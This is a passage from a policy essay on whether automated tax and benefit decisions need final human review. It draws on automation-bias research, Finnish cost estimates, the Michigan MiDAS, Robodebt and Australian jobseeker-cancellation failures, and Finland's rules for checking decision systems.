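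The law requires a tax notice to list the person's income and the tax on it, so the reader can check them. A benefit letter that cites only the income limit doesn't give the recipient any facts to dispute. A better letter would say that a named employer reported wages of 1,900 euros on 5 March, that the agency counted them as income for March, and that the recipient should send the payslip if she earned them earlier. The computer already has these facts, so including them would take almost no extra work.

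The letter about the late fee has to say that illness can be a valid reason for filing late, and how to report it. Otherwise, a taxpayer who was in hospital will probably conclude that the fee is right, since the deadline, the date the return arrived and the calculation may all be correct. If the letter includes this information, the review is free and collection is suspended, a person wrongly charged 100 euros risks losing little more than an hour.

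For the person who loses 800 euros a month, whether the review is a substitute for an official depends on its details. She can correct the employer's mistake without missing the rent if the letter identifies the wages and payments continue once she replies. But if the letter mentions only the income limit, payments stop at once and the review takes six months, she will be 4,800 euros short before anyone at the agency reads her explanation.

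## What an official's check corrects and what it costs

If an official had read her file before the payments stopped, she might have lost nothing. That depends on how well people spot a computer's mistakes, which researchers have tested more often in medicine, banking and child protection than in tax or benefits. Whether the state should pay for these checks also depends on what they cost, and Finland has published unusually specific estimates.

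### How often people catch a wrong answer

An official who distrusts an automated system may overturn a correct decision. This is called algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, which leads officials to let wrong decisions through. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts* (2026), a paper on university admissions, describes earlier experiments in which people lost faith in a forecasting program after seeing it make a mistake, although it was still more accurate than the human alternative.

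The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only about 20 per cent of the time, and even the most experienced only about 45 per cent.

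If the payslip is in the file, an official can compare it with the entry in the income register. This is easier than classifying a mammogram, which requires difficult judgement.

Explaining an automated recommendation can make a reviewer's decision less accurate. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short texts, sometimes with recommendations from a machine-learning model. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. A benefit program gives an official this kind of explanation when it shows "income above the limit, source: income register".

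A more basic difficulty, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983, is that an organisation installs a computer because it does a job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. The operator cannot redo the computer's work in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Similarly, a tax official can see that a salary of 190,000 euros is odd for a part-time cleaner, but cannot tell from plausible wages of 1,900 euros whether the employer entered them under the right person.

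### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may also accept some of a computer's answers more readily than others. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied this in the Netherlands for *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (2021). Their participants decided on schoolteachers' employment and saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

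The 605 participants in the first experiment did not follow the algorithm's advice more than the expert's, so the researchers found no automation bias. In the second, with 904 participants, people were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from a person or a machine made no significant difference.

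Alon-Barkat and Busuioc later repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no such selective acceptance. They suggested that the then-recent childcare benefit affair had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade with time.

A larger experiment by the European Commission's research service is less encouraging. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions. Some received no recommendations, and the others received them from one of two AI systems, only one of which was designed to be fair. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), participants were as likely to follow one system as the other. The fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

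Gaudeul and colleagues found in their experiment that a discriminatory system swayed people towards the discrimination it suggested. People also rejected recommendations from the fair system. A reviewer who follows good and bad advice equally often offers little protection against a biased program.

The participants also tended to put their employer's interests before fairness, as American caseworkers may do when payment errors could cost their state money.

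### When the official knows more than the computer

The best recent evidence in favour of human judgement comes from American child protection. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681. The trial gave some child protection workers an algorithm's assessment as they chose which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate.

Workers who had the algorithm directed more investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 per cent. Surveillance of Black children also fell. The workers did not simply follow the predictions, and simulations suggested that workers and the algorithm together would get better and fairer results than the algorithm alone.

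This is a real benefit to children rather than a laboratory score, so it is hard to argue that people only make a computer's decisions worse. But the choice depends on an uncertain future, and a worker may learn something from the report that the algorithm lacks. When a computer calculates tax from undisputed wages, an official who sees the same wages and tax scale has nothing to add.

In the case of the stopped benefit, an official who sees only the register entry will usually confirm the computer's result, but one who telephones the claimant and learns that the wages are back pay can correct it. A law that requires "review" without requiring contact with the claimant may therefore achieve very little, even if every official is conscientious.

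### Warnings, time and training

Some designers want the computer to warn the official when its confidence in a recommendation is low. Suppose a machine-learning model makes 10,000 recommendations, 300 of them wrong, and attaches warnings to 1,000, including 200 of the wrong ones. Officials study those 1,000 closely and correct 150 errors. They approve the other 9,000 without reading them. The office has used its staff efficiently, correcting half of the errors by examining a tenth of the cases.

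But the other 9,000 decisions have had no real review. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that, under British law, an official who routinely approves recommendations that arrive without a warning may in substance be releasing fully automated decisions, even though the agency can point to a human in every case. If a legislature wants to allow this, it should exempt the 9,000 decisions openly and attach safeguards.

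Warnings of this kind also need a model that estimates its own uncertainty. A rule-based program that compares 1,900 euros with a limit of 1,500 produces no such estimate. It can still alert an official when two sources disagree, and the EDPS recommends this for welfare systems when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. Someone has to build the alert in advance, because a program does not refer a case to an official just because the case is unusual.

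Most evidence on how time affects an official's check is indirect. The EDPS cites aviation research suggesting that automation bias gets worse under time pressure, and notes that social media moderators often have only seconds to judge a post. German tax officials have much longer, up to 20 minutes for an employee's return. But the extra time helps little if the only remaining question is whether two people live together, because an official cannot settle that from the file.

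The case for training rests partly on the radiologists, among whom experience more than doubled the success rate on misleading cases, although years of practice are not the same as a course. In the Basque Country, police and judges used a tool that predicts severe partner violence, often without enough training to interpret its scores, and some followed its recommendations uncritically. Training would presumably have helped them, but it would help less in an office where staff already understand the computer and have good reasons not to contradict it.

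### What makes a review real

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to intervene. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) concludes in *How Context Matters*, a study of these job centres, that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shape how staff oversee an algorithm, which makes their legal authority to reject a result only one factor.

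A useful review needs an official with authority, time, information and enough independence to disagree. Wagner and colleagues (2025) similarly ask of any arrangement what options, data and time the human has, and what accountability comes with the decision. The EDPS lists four conditions from earlier research: the system must let the official intervene, and the official must have the relevant information, be able to override the result and intend to do the job properly. The EDPS asks for time separately.

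Independence is the hardest of these to write into law. A statute can let an official depart from the computer's decision, but it cannot easily stop a manager from asking why she did so 40 times last month when her colleagues did so twice. If only departures need a reason, agreeing is always less work, so an agency could at least require a short written reason either way.

Data protection authorities have tried to turn these ideas into tests. The ICO, Britain's regulator, asks whether a human can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. When it examined recruitment software, most employers said that the software only supported their decisions, but the evidence indicated that in practice they let it decide alone. The employers may have believed what they said. That is worrying because an agency may also sincerely believe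 that its officials review decisions when they do not.

The Dutch data protection authority published a consultation paper, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March and its final guidance in July. The authority expects the person assessing a case to consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). For the stopped benefit, the official would have to ask when the claimant earned the wages.

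Courts have also looked at working practices. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London's councils, describes an Austrian case in which the court considered whether the authority trained its advisers to make independent assessments, kept records and discussed results with the people concerned. The court also considered routine scrutiny by staff and the right to an independent review. An agency can prove most of this with documents, though a training certificate shows only that an official attended.

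Legal scholars had warned about sham reviews some years earlier. Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and argued that people generally cannot do the oversight the policies require, and that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms. He also argued that laws that restrict only "solely" automated decisions create a perverse incentive, since an agency can escape the restriction by adding an official who approves everything. The ICO's findings on recruitment support his argument about the incentive, but the child protection trial is a good reason not to accept his broader claim that people generally cannot do this oversight.

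Britain has since weakened that incentive by allowing most fully automated decisions, subject to safeguards. Shoosmiths point out that organisations no longer need to involve a human just to make the process lawful, unless they use sensitive data. The change may end some pointless approvals, but an agency short of money could also use it to abolish reviews that were working.

Haitsma and Brink's *From Human Intervention to Human Involvement* broadens the question from the official who reviews a single decision to the other people who take part in automated administration. This broader view is useful if it leads agencies to involve caseworkers when they design a program. But the woman with the wrong wages would be worse off if "involvement" came to mean only that a caseworker had attended a design meeting years before her decision.

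An agency can test whether its officials really review the program's results. It might put 50 cases with known errors among an official's ordinary work and count how many she corrects. It could also give two groups of officials the same file with different computer results. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts* similarly examines whether a different score leads to a different decision about the same person. If every official confirms whichever result appears on the screen, the review has no effect. The share of results that officials change is less informative by itself, because a rate of 0.2 per cent could mean that officials aren't checking carefully or that the program rarely makes mistakes.

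### What checking would cost in Finland

The Finnish tax office makes more than 16 million decisions a year. In 2021 roughly half of them, about 8 million, set a person's or company's withholding rate or advance tax, and the basic calculation for these decisions is in practice always automatic. About 7.4 million other decisions, on income tax and property tax, are fully automated.

The Finnish Government said that checking individuals' withholding and advance tax would take at least 800 staff-years and 48 million euros. The checks would cover about 5 million people, which works out at 9.60 euros and, if an official works 1,600 hours a year, about 15 minutes per person.

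The Government had an interest in a high figure because it was defending automation. But 15 minutes is not excessive, and the estimate is close to the cost of hearings on larger late fees, which works out at 12 euros per case. At the estimated cost per case, having officials also check the 7.4 million automated income and property tax decisions would add about 71 million euros a year, or nearly 1,200 more staff.

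Checking withholding rates is also a poor use of this money. If a computer sets someone's rate too high and the employer withholds an extra 20 euros a month, the person is 240 euros short by the end of the year but gets it back after the final assessment. In the meantime, they can ask for a new rate. The tax cards have to reach about 5 million people and their employers on time, so a slow check might do more harm than the errors it was meant to catch.

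### The break-even rule

In purely financial terms, final human review is worthwhile if the share of checked decisions that officials correct, multiplied by the average loss from each error, is greater than the cost of a check. If a check costs 9.60 euros and each error is a wrongly charged 100-euro fee, officials would have to correct more than 9.6 per cent of the decisions they check. If each error costs a claimant one month's benefit of 800 euros, they would have to correct more than 1.2 per cent.

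The result depends heavily on how long a check takes and how long an error lasts. Finding out whether two people live together takes two hours, which would cost 75 euros at the same staff costs.

| Loss from one error | Share to correct, 15-minute check (9.60 euros) | Share to correct, two-hour check (75 euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 100-euro fee | 9.6% | 75% |
| One month's benefit, 800 euros | 1.2% | 9.4% |
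| Three months' benefit, 2,400 euros | 0.4% | 3.1% |

The share of late fees that officials excuse is far below the threshold at which checking every fee would save more than it costs. Finnish officials granted about 1,400 requests for relief in 2019, less than 0.5 per cent of the roughly 300,000 late fees the office charges in a year. Even if ten times as many people had a good excuse, checking every fee would cost more than it saved. The average fee is also only 55 euros, which raises the threshold to about 17 per cent.

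Errors in benefit decisions can easily be common enough to justify the cost of a check. The lower of the reversal rates in Mathews v. Eldridge, 3.3 per cent, would justify a 15-minute check, but not a full hearing over a single month's payment. In Michigan, where a later review found that about 93 per cent of a large group of automated fraud findings were wrong, almost any check would have paid for itself.

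The rule depends on the number of corrections, but an agency usually knows at best the number of errors. If officials catch 40 per cent of the wrong decisions, a 15-minute check breaks even at an error rate of 24 per cent for the fee and 3 per cent for one month's benefit. Officials also make mistakes. Suppose they review 10,000 decisions to stop a benefit, 300 of which are wrong. They correct 120 of these but also wrongly reverse 50 correct decisions, letting people keep money they are not entitled to. If each mistake involves 800 euros, the net gain is 70 corrections, or 56,000 euros, while the checks cost 96,000 euros.

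### What the rule leaves out

An economist might object that the 800 euros are not lost, because the agency still has the money and can pay it later. On this view, the true loss is whatever the missing payment causes, such as interest on a loan, an eviction or a month of skipped meals. That loss may be close to nothing for a claimant with savings, but for one without, it may be several thousand euros or harm that money can't repair. The rule can therefore overvalue or undervalue review, and it is most likely to undervalue it for the people who need it most.

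It also counts a euro the same whoever loses it, and gives no value to being heard. A claimant who explains her circumstances to an official benefits from being heard, even if she is still refused and the check corrects no error. Courts regard a hearing as a right partly for this reason, and a legislature cannot satisfy them by showing that hearings cost more than they save.

An official's check should be compared with the next best safeguard, not with no safeguard. If 2 per cent of decisions to stop a benefit would be wrong, checking them all looks worthwhile because the error rate is above the 1.2 per cent threshold. But a letter sent two weeks beforehand might lead three-quarters of the people wrongly affected to report the mistake, leaving errors in only 0.5 per cent of decisions for the check to find. If each error is counted as one month's loss, the check is then no longer worthwhile.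 Yet those who did not reply may include people who were ill, could not read the letter or had no fixed address, so an agency that skips the check for everyone saves money at their expense. It could instead have an official try to reach only the people who did not reply.

A check can also cost much more than the official's time. If an agency keeps paying the benefit for two weeks while a case waits in the queue, each person who was not entitled to it receives about 373 euros too much. When 98 of every 100 decisions to stop the benefit are correct, this adds around 366 euros per decision to a check that costs 9.60 euros. The agency may recover some of the money, but that puts people into debt. It would do better to schedule the check after the computer finds the wages and before the next payment date, so the wait costs nothing.

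With new claims, by contrast, the applicant bears the delay. Requiring an official to review every application may therefore harm the same people whom a check before stopping payments would protect. Exempting only favourable decisions from review avoids much of this harm.

### Delay, consistency and a Swedish audit

The Finnish Government also supported automation because it expected decisions to be faster, and to be more uniform since the same rules would apply in the same way to similar cases. It added that returning to manual work would increase the risk of human error and so could weaken taxpayers' legal protection.

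The argument about speed is convincing for routine cases. Hungary's much shorter time limit for automatic decisions shows how much sooner an applicant can get an answer. The Government also hoped to move the staff it saved to difficult cases, but its bill did not require the tax office to do so.

Uniformity is an advantage when the rule is right. Two people who file 35 days late should pay the same penalty, and a computer charges them the same. Human review makes penalties less uniform, sometimes for a good reason, such as one person having been in hospital, and sometimes only because one official is stricter than another. When the rule is wrong, a computer applies the same error to everyone, and the Government's argument about human error does not address that problem.

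The Swedish National Audit Office audited automated decisions on parental benefit, individuals' income tax and driving licence permits in *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020). It found that automation had made the agencies more efficient and had in some respects improved legal certainty, partly through more equal treatment. But it also found that the agencies did too little to control and follow up their automated decisions.

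That criticism matters to anyone applying the break-even rule. An agency can estimate the cost of a check fairly easily from salaries and working hours, but it can't know what share of decisions a check would correct unless someone re-examines a sample of automated decisions and works out what each should have been. An agency that has never done this has no basis for claiming that human review would not be worth the money.

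## Adverse benefit decisions automated in Michigan and Australia

Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined its automated fraud findings only after it had issued about 40,000 of them. In Australia, it took court cases and a royal commission to establish what had gone wrong with several hundred thousand automated benefit debts. A later Australian scheme cancelled jobseekers' payments without the discretionary decision that the law required. All three schemes made adverse decisions about people with little money, for whom final human review should matter most. But officials took part in more of these decisions than the usual accounts suggest, so it is unclear what a duty of review would have changed.

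### Michigan: from a wage mismatch to a fraud finding

Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013, partly to find people who had received unemployment benefit while earning. The system compared claimants' reports with the wages employers declared each quarter, and could spread a quarterly total evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks.

Suppose a woman earns 1,000 dollars a week for the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. Her employer correctly declares 6,000 dollars. Averaged over the quarter's 13 weeks, that is about 460 dollars a week, so she seems to have hidden that much in each of the seven weeks for which she truthfully reported no earnings.

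MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether she had intentionally given false information. She had ten days to reply. Because MiDAS also searched claims from earlier years, the agency often placed the form in an online account that people had stopped opening once their benefit ended, or posted it to an old address. The computer recorded fraud if no reply came in time, and some replies led to the same result.

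Under Michigan law, fraud requires intent, and neither a mismatch nor silence proves intent. The penalty was usually four times the benefit, so someone who had received 2,500 dollars would owe 12,500 dollars in repayment and penalty, plus interest at 12 per cent a year. Claimants had 30 days to protest. After that, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages, which was how many first learned they had been accused. By then, their right to request a review had expired.

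The agency stopped finding fraud by computer alone in 2015, after claimants had sued in federal court. It first re-examined 22,427 of the computer-only findings and concluded that 93 per cent were wrong. Across all 40,195 such findings, it concluded that 85 per cent were wrong. The agency also re-examined 22,589 findings in which staff had been involved and found that 44 per cent were wrong.

This comparison is the closest the three cases come to measuring the value of human involvement. If the computer-only findings had been wrong 44 per cent of the time, like those involving staff, they would have included about 17,700 false accusations instead of 34,200. However, the two groups were not alike. Staff may have handled more of the cases in which the claimant had replied, and "some part" can mean very little. An error rate of 44 per cent is also far too high for accusations of fraud, and it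 left roughly 9,900 people wrongly accused in cases involving staff.

The agency seized Grant Bauserman's tax refunds over a fraud allegation that it later withdrew. He sued the agency in state court in 2015, and it argued that he had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that his time to sue ran from the seizure, not from the notice. In July 2022 it held, 4–3, that people could claim damages from the state for violations of their right to due process under Michigan's constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, nine years after MiDAS started.

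Michigan law now forbids a fraud finding based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer. An employee or agent must first examine the facts and independently determine that the violation was intentional. This rule requires final human review for a single type of decision.

### Robodebt: half a year's wages spread over the year

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that searched for past overpayments of Australian benefits. It began as a pilot in 2015, moved online in 2016 and ended in late 2019. Most of these benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held an annual figure. If the person supplied no better earnings information, the scheme divided the tax office's figure by the number of fortnights it covered, often all 26 in the year.

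Suppose a man earned 26,000 dollars from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, then lost his job and claimed benefit from January to June. For simplicity, the benefit in this example is 550 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above 100.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
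| Benefit paid | $0 | $550 |
| Benefit due on actual income | $0 | $550 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | not claimed | $100 |
| Alleged overpayment | none | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the alleged debt comes to 5,850 dollars. He owes nothing.

A second person has no job until January, then claims benefit for six months while hiding wages of 2,000 dollars a fortnight. Their annual income is the same, so the formula produces the same debt of 5,850 dollars. But this person, the only one of the two who did anything wrong, owes 7,150 dollars.

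The tax data in this example are correct, but it is an error to use them to determine income in single fortnights. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) similarly observed that the kind of information used had changed while the calculation had not. Before 2015, officials sometimes averaged income, but they usually tried to get payroll records from the employer first. They completed about 20,000 reviews a year, whereas the online system sent up to 20,000 letters a week.

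Those letters shifted the work of proving income to the recipient. Anyone who did not answer or could no longer find payslips from several years before received a debt based on the average. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) contrasts this with a Swedish student welfare programme, where case officers explained the figures and gave people an immediate chance to correct them.

According to the Federal Court, the Commonwealth had unlawfully claimed about 1.76 billion dollars from some 433,000 people, an average of roughly 4,100 dollars each, and had collected about 751 million of it. Santow and Sacher (2026), of the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, put the number affected higher, at half a million, and the cost of addressing the injustice at about 2 billion dollars. The government abandoned the debts and agreed to pay 112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another 475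 million. Justice Murphy approved the first settlement in 2021 and called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration".

The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Averaged income alone could not show that a person had been overpaid in a particular fortnight, so it could not establish a debt. Lawyers in the responsible department had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, yet the proposal to ministers did not mention this problem. A law firm reached the same view in 2018, and the department left the advice in draft.

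The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes the Commission's conclusion that automation, by "removing the human element", was a key factor in the harm.

Individual appeals did little to stop the scheme. From 2017, some tribunal members ruled that averaging was unlawful, but the government did not appeal, so no court considered the point. *The Automated Welfare State* describes this as gaming the system of review and calculates that tribunals corrected only one in 2,000 debts. The scheme ended after Deanna Amato took her case to the Federal Court, where the government conceded in November 2019 that it had no proper basis for her debt.

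### Jobseeker payments: "must" becomes "may"

The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises Australian jobseekers who repeatedly miss appointments, job applications and other obligations. In its last phase, a first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and a second costs two. A third ends the payment, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again.

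For each of these third failures, an official looked into whether the jobseeker had a reasonable excuse and recorded the answer. If the answer was no, the computer cancelled the payment at once. Until April 2022 this matched the statute, under which the authority "must" impose the penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so somebody had to consider whether cancellation was the right response even when there was no excuse. For example, a person who missed a morning appointment might have turned up the same afternoon. But neither the computer nor the instructions to officials changed. Between April 2022 and July 2024 the agencies made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people.

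The Commonwealth Ombudsman traced the mistake to two teams in the employment department, DEWR. The policy team assumed the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording meant. DEWR told the benefit agency, Services Australia, that it was making the law more flexible but did not want to change any process. Services Australia replied that it was "critically important" to discuss the point. The two agencies met four days later, after which the question no longer appeared in the record.

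DEWR's external lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. DEWR received draft advice in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. The Ombudsman thought the department had in effect passed the risk to jobseekers while it waited for certainty. Quality checks had not caught the problem because they tested decisions against a policy that everyone assumed was lawful.

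The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected but 16 per cent of those using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

By December 2025, DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 people, at an average of about 1,440 dollars. It had decided to compensate only those whose payments would have continued if an official had exercised the discretion properly. By its own assessment, about two-thirds of the 964 people would therefore have kept their payments, although reviewers who know they are correcting a mistake may be more generous than officials would have been at the time.

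The staff time required does not excuse the failure to consider these cases properly. At two hours each, 985 cases would have taken 1,970 hours over 27 months, or little more than half of one official's working time.

The total may be much larger. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also noted concerns about cancellations under another provision, which covers people who fail to reconnect with the service within four weeks. It cited a press analysis that estimated unlawful cancellations had affected more than 300,000 people.

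### Five causes

The three schemes share several faults, but not in the same proportions.

| Cause | MiDAS | Robodebt | Jobseeker cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful rule | Fraud without proof of intent | Debt based on averaged income | Cancellation without the required choice |
| Unsuitable data | Quarterly wages used for single weeks | Annual income used for single fortnights | Thin notes from employment services |
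| Burden of proof | Silence counted as fraud | Recipient had to disprove the average | Statute made the jobseeker show an excuse |
| Missed warnings | Mass of protests and a federal lawsuit | Legal advice in 2014, tribunal rulings from 2017 | Query in 2021, legal advice in 2023 |
| Official before the decision | None in about 40,000 cases | Often none at first, more later | Yes, but only on the excuse |

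A test that exempts decisions without discretion from human review would have required review for only the last of these schemes. An Australian benefit debt involves no discretion, because the law fixes the amount once the fortnightly income is known, and the program that calculated it was rule-based. Michigan's fraud decisions involved none either, because whether someone lied on purpose is a question of fact and the statute set the penalty. Finland's test might have stopped MiDAS, but only if the agency had admitted that a finding of intent needs individual consideration. The jobseeker cancellations would have passed a no-discretion test for four years, until one word in the law changed.

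In Robodebt, the burden of proof probably mattered more than the lack of human review. If the agency had needed evidence of earnings in each fortnight before it could claim a debt, the computer could not have issued most of these demands, whether or not an official checked them. In Michigan, a rule that sent unanswered questionnaires to an official would have had much of the same effect.

The evidence people can obtain also matters. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) coded 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions. Among the concluded cases, challengers won 101 of 109 when they obtained at least some evidence about how the system had treated them, and one of 11 when they obtained none. Stewart warns that selection almost certainly explains much of the gap, since people with good cases can more easily get lawyers and documents. But a Robodebt recipient who had no payslips, and whose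 income had been averaged without explanation, was clearly in the weaker group, those without such evidence.

### Would an official have applied the same rule?

There is a good argument that final human review would have changed little, because officials follow instructions. If the manual says to average annual income, an official will average it, more slowly than the computer and with some arithmetic errors. Robodebt supports this, because the department gave staff a larger part in the process after 2017 and kept averaging until late 2019. The jobseeker cancellations are stronger evidence. An official spoke to the jobseeker and examined the excuse every time, yet the agencies did not notice that the cancellations had become unlawful until external lawyers pointed it out after about 17 months. The officials' process had no step for exercising the new discretion.

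People notice absurd results. An official reviewing the Robodebt example would see that the man applied for benefit in January because his job had ended, yet the calculation includes earnings of 1,000 dollars a fortnight from that job until June. Nobody needs legal training to find this odd. In Michigan, an official would at least have had to look for evidence that the claimant meant to deceive, and most files contained none.

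Some officials did notice. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 warning that Robodebt was raising debts people did not owe. The department kept the scheme. The reply is therefore right about what officials can see, but it holds only if they are allowed to act on it. Final human review requires the power to change the outcome, and an official lacks that power if they can only confirm the computer's calculation or report a worry to a manager who has to deliver savings.

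Review would also have slowed the scheme. At the old pace of 20,000 a year, the agency would have reached perhaps 90,000 people before the scheme ended, instead of more than 400,000. An unlawful method would still have harmed many of them. In a lawful scheme, the delay would only be a drawback, but an agency that has to pay an official for every demand has some reason to ask whether the demands are worth sending.

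Contact with the person probably matters more than the official's alertness. The Commonwealth Ombudsman watched interviews with jobseekers and found that the notes passed on by employment services were often minimal and generic. The outcome depended most on how well the jobseeker could explain her circumstances to a stranger. In one quarter of 2024, 61 per cent of the findings that someone was not capable of meeting the requirements rested on newly disclosed information, which an official deciding from the file would have missed.

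Final human review would therefore probably have prevented most of the false fraud findings in Michigan, provided the reviewer had to establish intent. It would have prevented many Robodebts only if officials had been free to reject the averaged income. In the jobseeker scheme, reviewing the excuse again would have achieved nothing, but having a person decide whether to cancel payments at all might have kept about 650 people on them.

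### Australia's legal response

DEWR has accepted that last point. In December 2025 the government funded human decision-makers to consider matters such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness before anyone loses a payment, according to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Duggan (2026), in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, said that cancellations for persistent failures would stay paused until these decision-makers were in place. Cancellations for missing the four-week deadline to reconnect resumed on 26 October 2026, and DEWR (2026) expects the other cancellations to resume early in 2027. An independent review had compared the scheme with those of New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. None of those four relied on a high level of automation, according to InnovationAus' *Australia’s automated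 compliance tech a global outlier*.

General legislation has moved more slowly. The Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. The government accepted both recommendations but has enacted neither. On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026 to carry them out. The bill would require agencies to assess the risks of a system, tell people when a computer has decided their case and give them a prompt review. For high-risk decisions, it would also require oversight by people with power to override the computer. The machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) adds that the bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements and would not itself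 authorise any automation.

The bill sorts decisions by risk. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), the policy paper behind it, gives the cancellation of a benefit payment as an example of a high-risk use and accepts that some low-risk uses may not need a right of review. It also reports that nearly 85 per cent of 761 constituents wanted human oversight of every decision, which is more than the paper proposes. The ban on automating discretion would have covered the jobseeker cancellations from April 2022. How the bill treated Robodebt would have depended on the risk assessment, and a department that had ignored its own lawyers might not have assessed itself strictly. The independent oversight the paper calls for therefore seems at least as important as the human check.

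According to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General is to lead that work, and that of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions, only four said on their websites that they did so. A Privacy Act duty to be more open about automated decisions takes effect on 10 December 2026, and MinterEllison (2026) expects it to bind both agencies and companies. Under federal drafting guidance from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026), new provisions on automated decisions should already include transparency requirements and safeguards.

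Meanwhile, the government has proposed automating more decisions. Its 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would let computers make "evaluative determinations". The term covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. This is almost the reverse of the German and Finnish tests. One argument for standardising such decisions is that two caseworkers can reach different answers about the same person. When the scheme's agency proposed scored assessments in 2021, it also wanted to reduce the advantage of applicants who could obtain good medical reports. It shelved that plan after critics called it robo-planning. Santow and Sacher object to the new bill's lack of safeguards and want it to specify which decisions are safe to automate.

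In Australian aged care, a program has set each older person's level of funding since November 2025, using findings that a human assessor enters after a visit. At first, the assessor could not change the result. Anyone who asked for a review got another assessment, which went through the same program. By mid-2026 the department had received 834 requests for review, some from people whose health had declined and whose funding level had dropped. The Senate passed a bill to restore the assessors' judgement. The government then allowed assessors to override the program, but only where its result is "clearly incorrect".

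## Checking the system instead of every case

Robodebt's fault was in a rule, and someone with the authority to reject that rule could have stopped the scheme before the first letter went out. Checking a program takes far less work than checking its decisions one by one, so a legislature that gives up final human review can demand a lot in return. Finland sets out its demands in unusual detail in chapter 6a of the Information Management Act, which parliament added through Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023). The chapter has applied to new systems since May 2023, and agencies with older ones had 18 months to comply.

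### From a written rule to a running program

Suppose an agency wants a computer to stop the 800-euro benefit when the income register shows wages above the limit. Under chapter 6a, the agency first has to put its rules in writing. The document must show that the rules are lawful and do not discriminate. It must also explain how the agency investigates the facts and hears the claimant, and how it gives reasons or why it may omit them. The agency must record who approved the document, and the approver's job is to check that it is lawful. For this benefit, a good approver would ask how the rules treat back pay.

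Before the launch and whenever it changes the procedure, the agency must make sure the program does what the document describes. The law doesn't specify how. A careful agency would have lawyers work out the answers to difficult hypothetical cases, such as wages exactly at the limit or two employers in one month. It would also run last year's real cases through the program and investigate every result that differs from the official's decision.

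Such tests compare the program with the document, so they cannot show whether the document itself is wrong. Robodebt would have passed them, because the program averaged income as instructed. Only the person approving the document could have stopped it, and a department that leaves its lawyers' advice in draft might easily find someone willing to approve.

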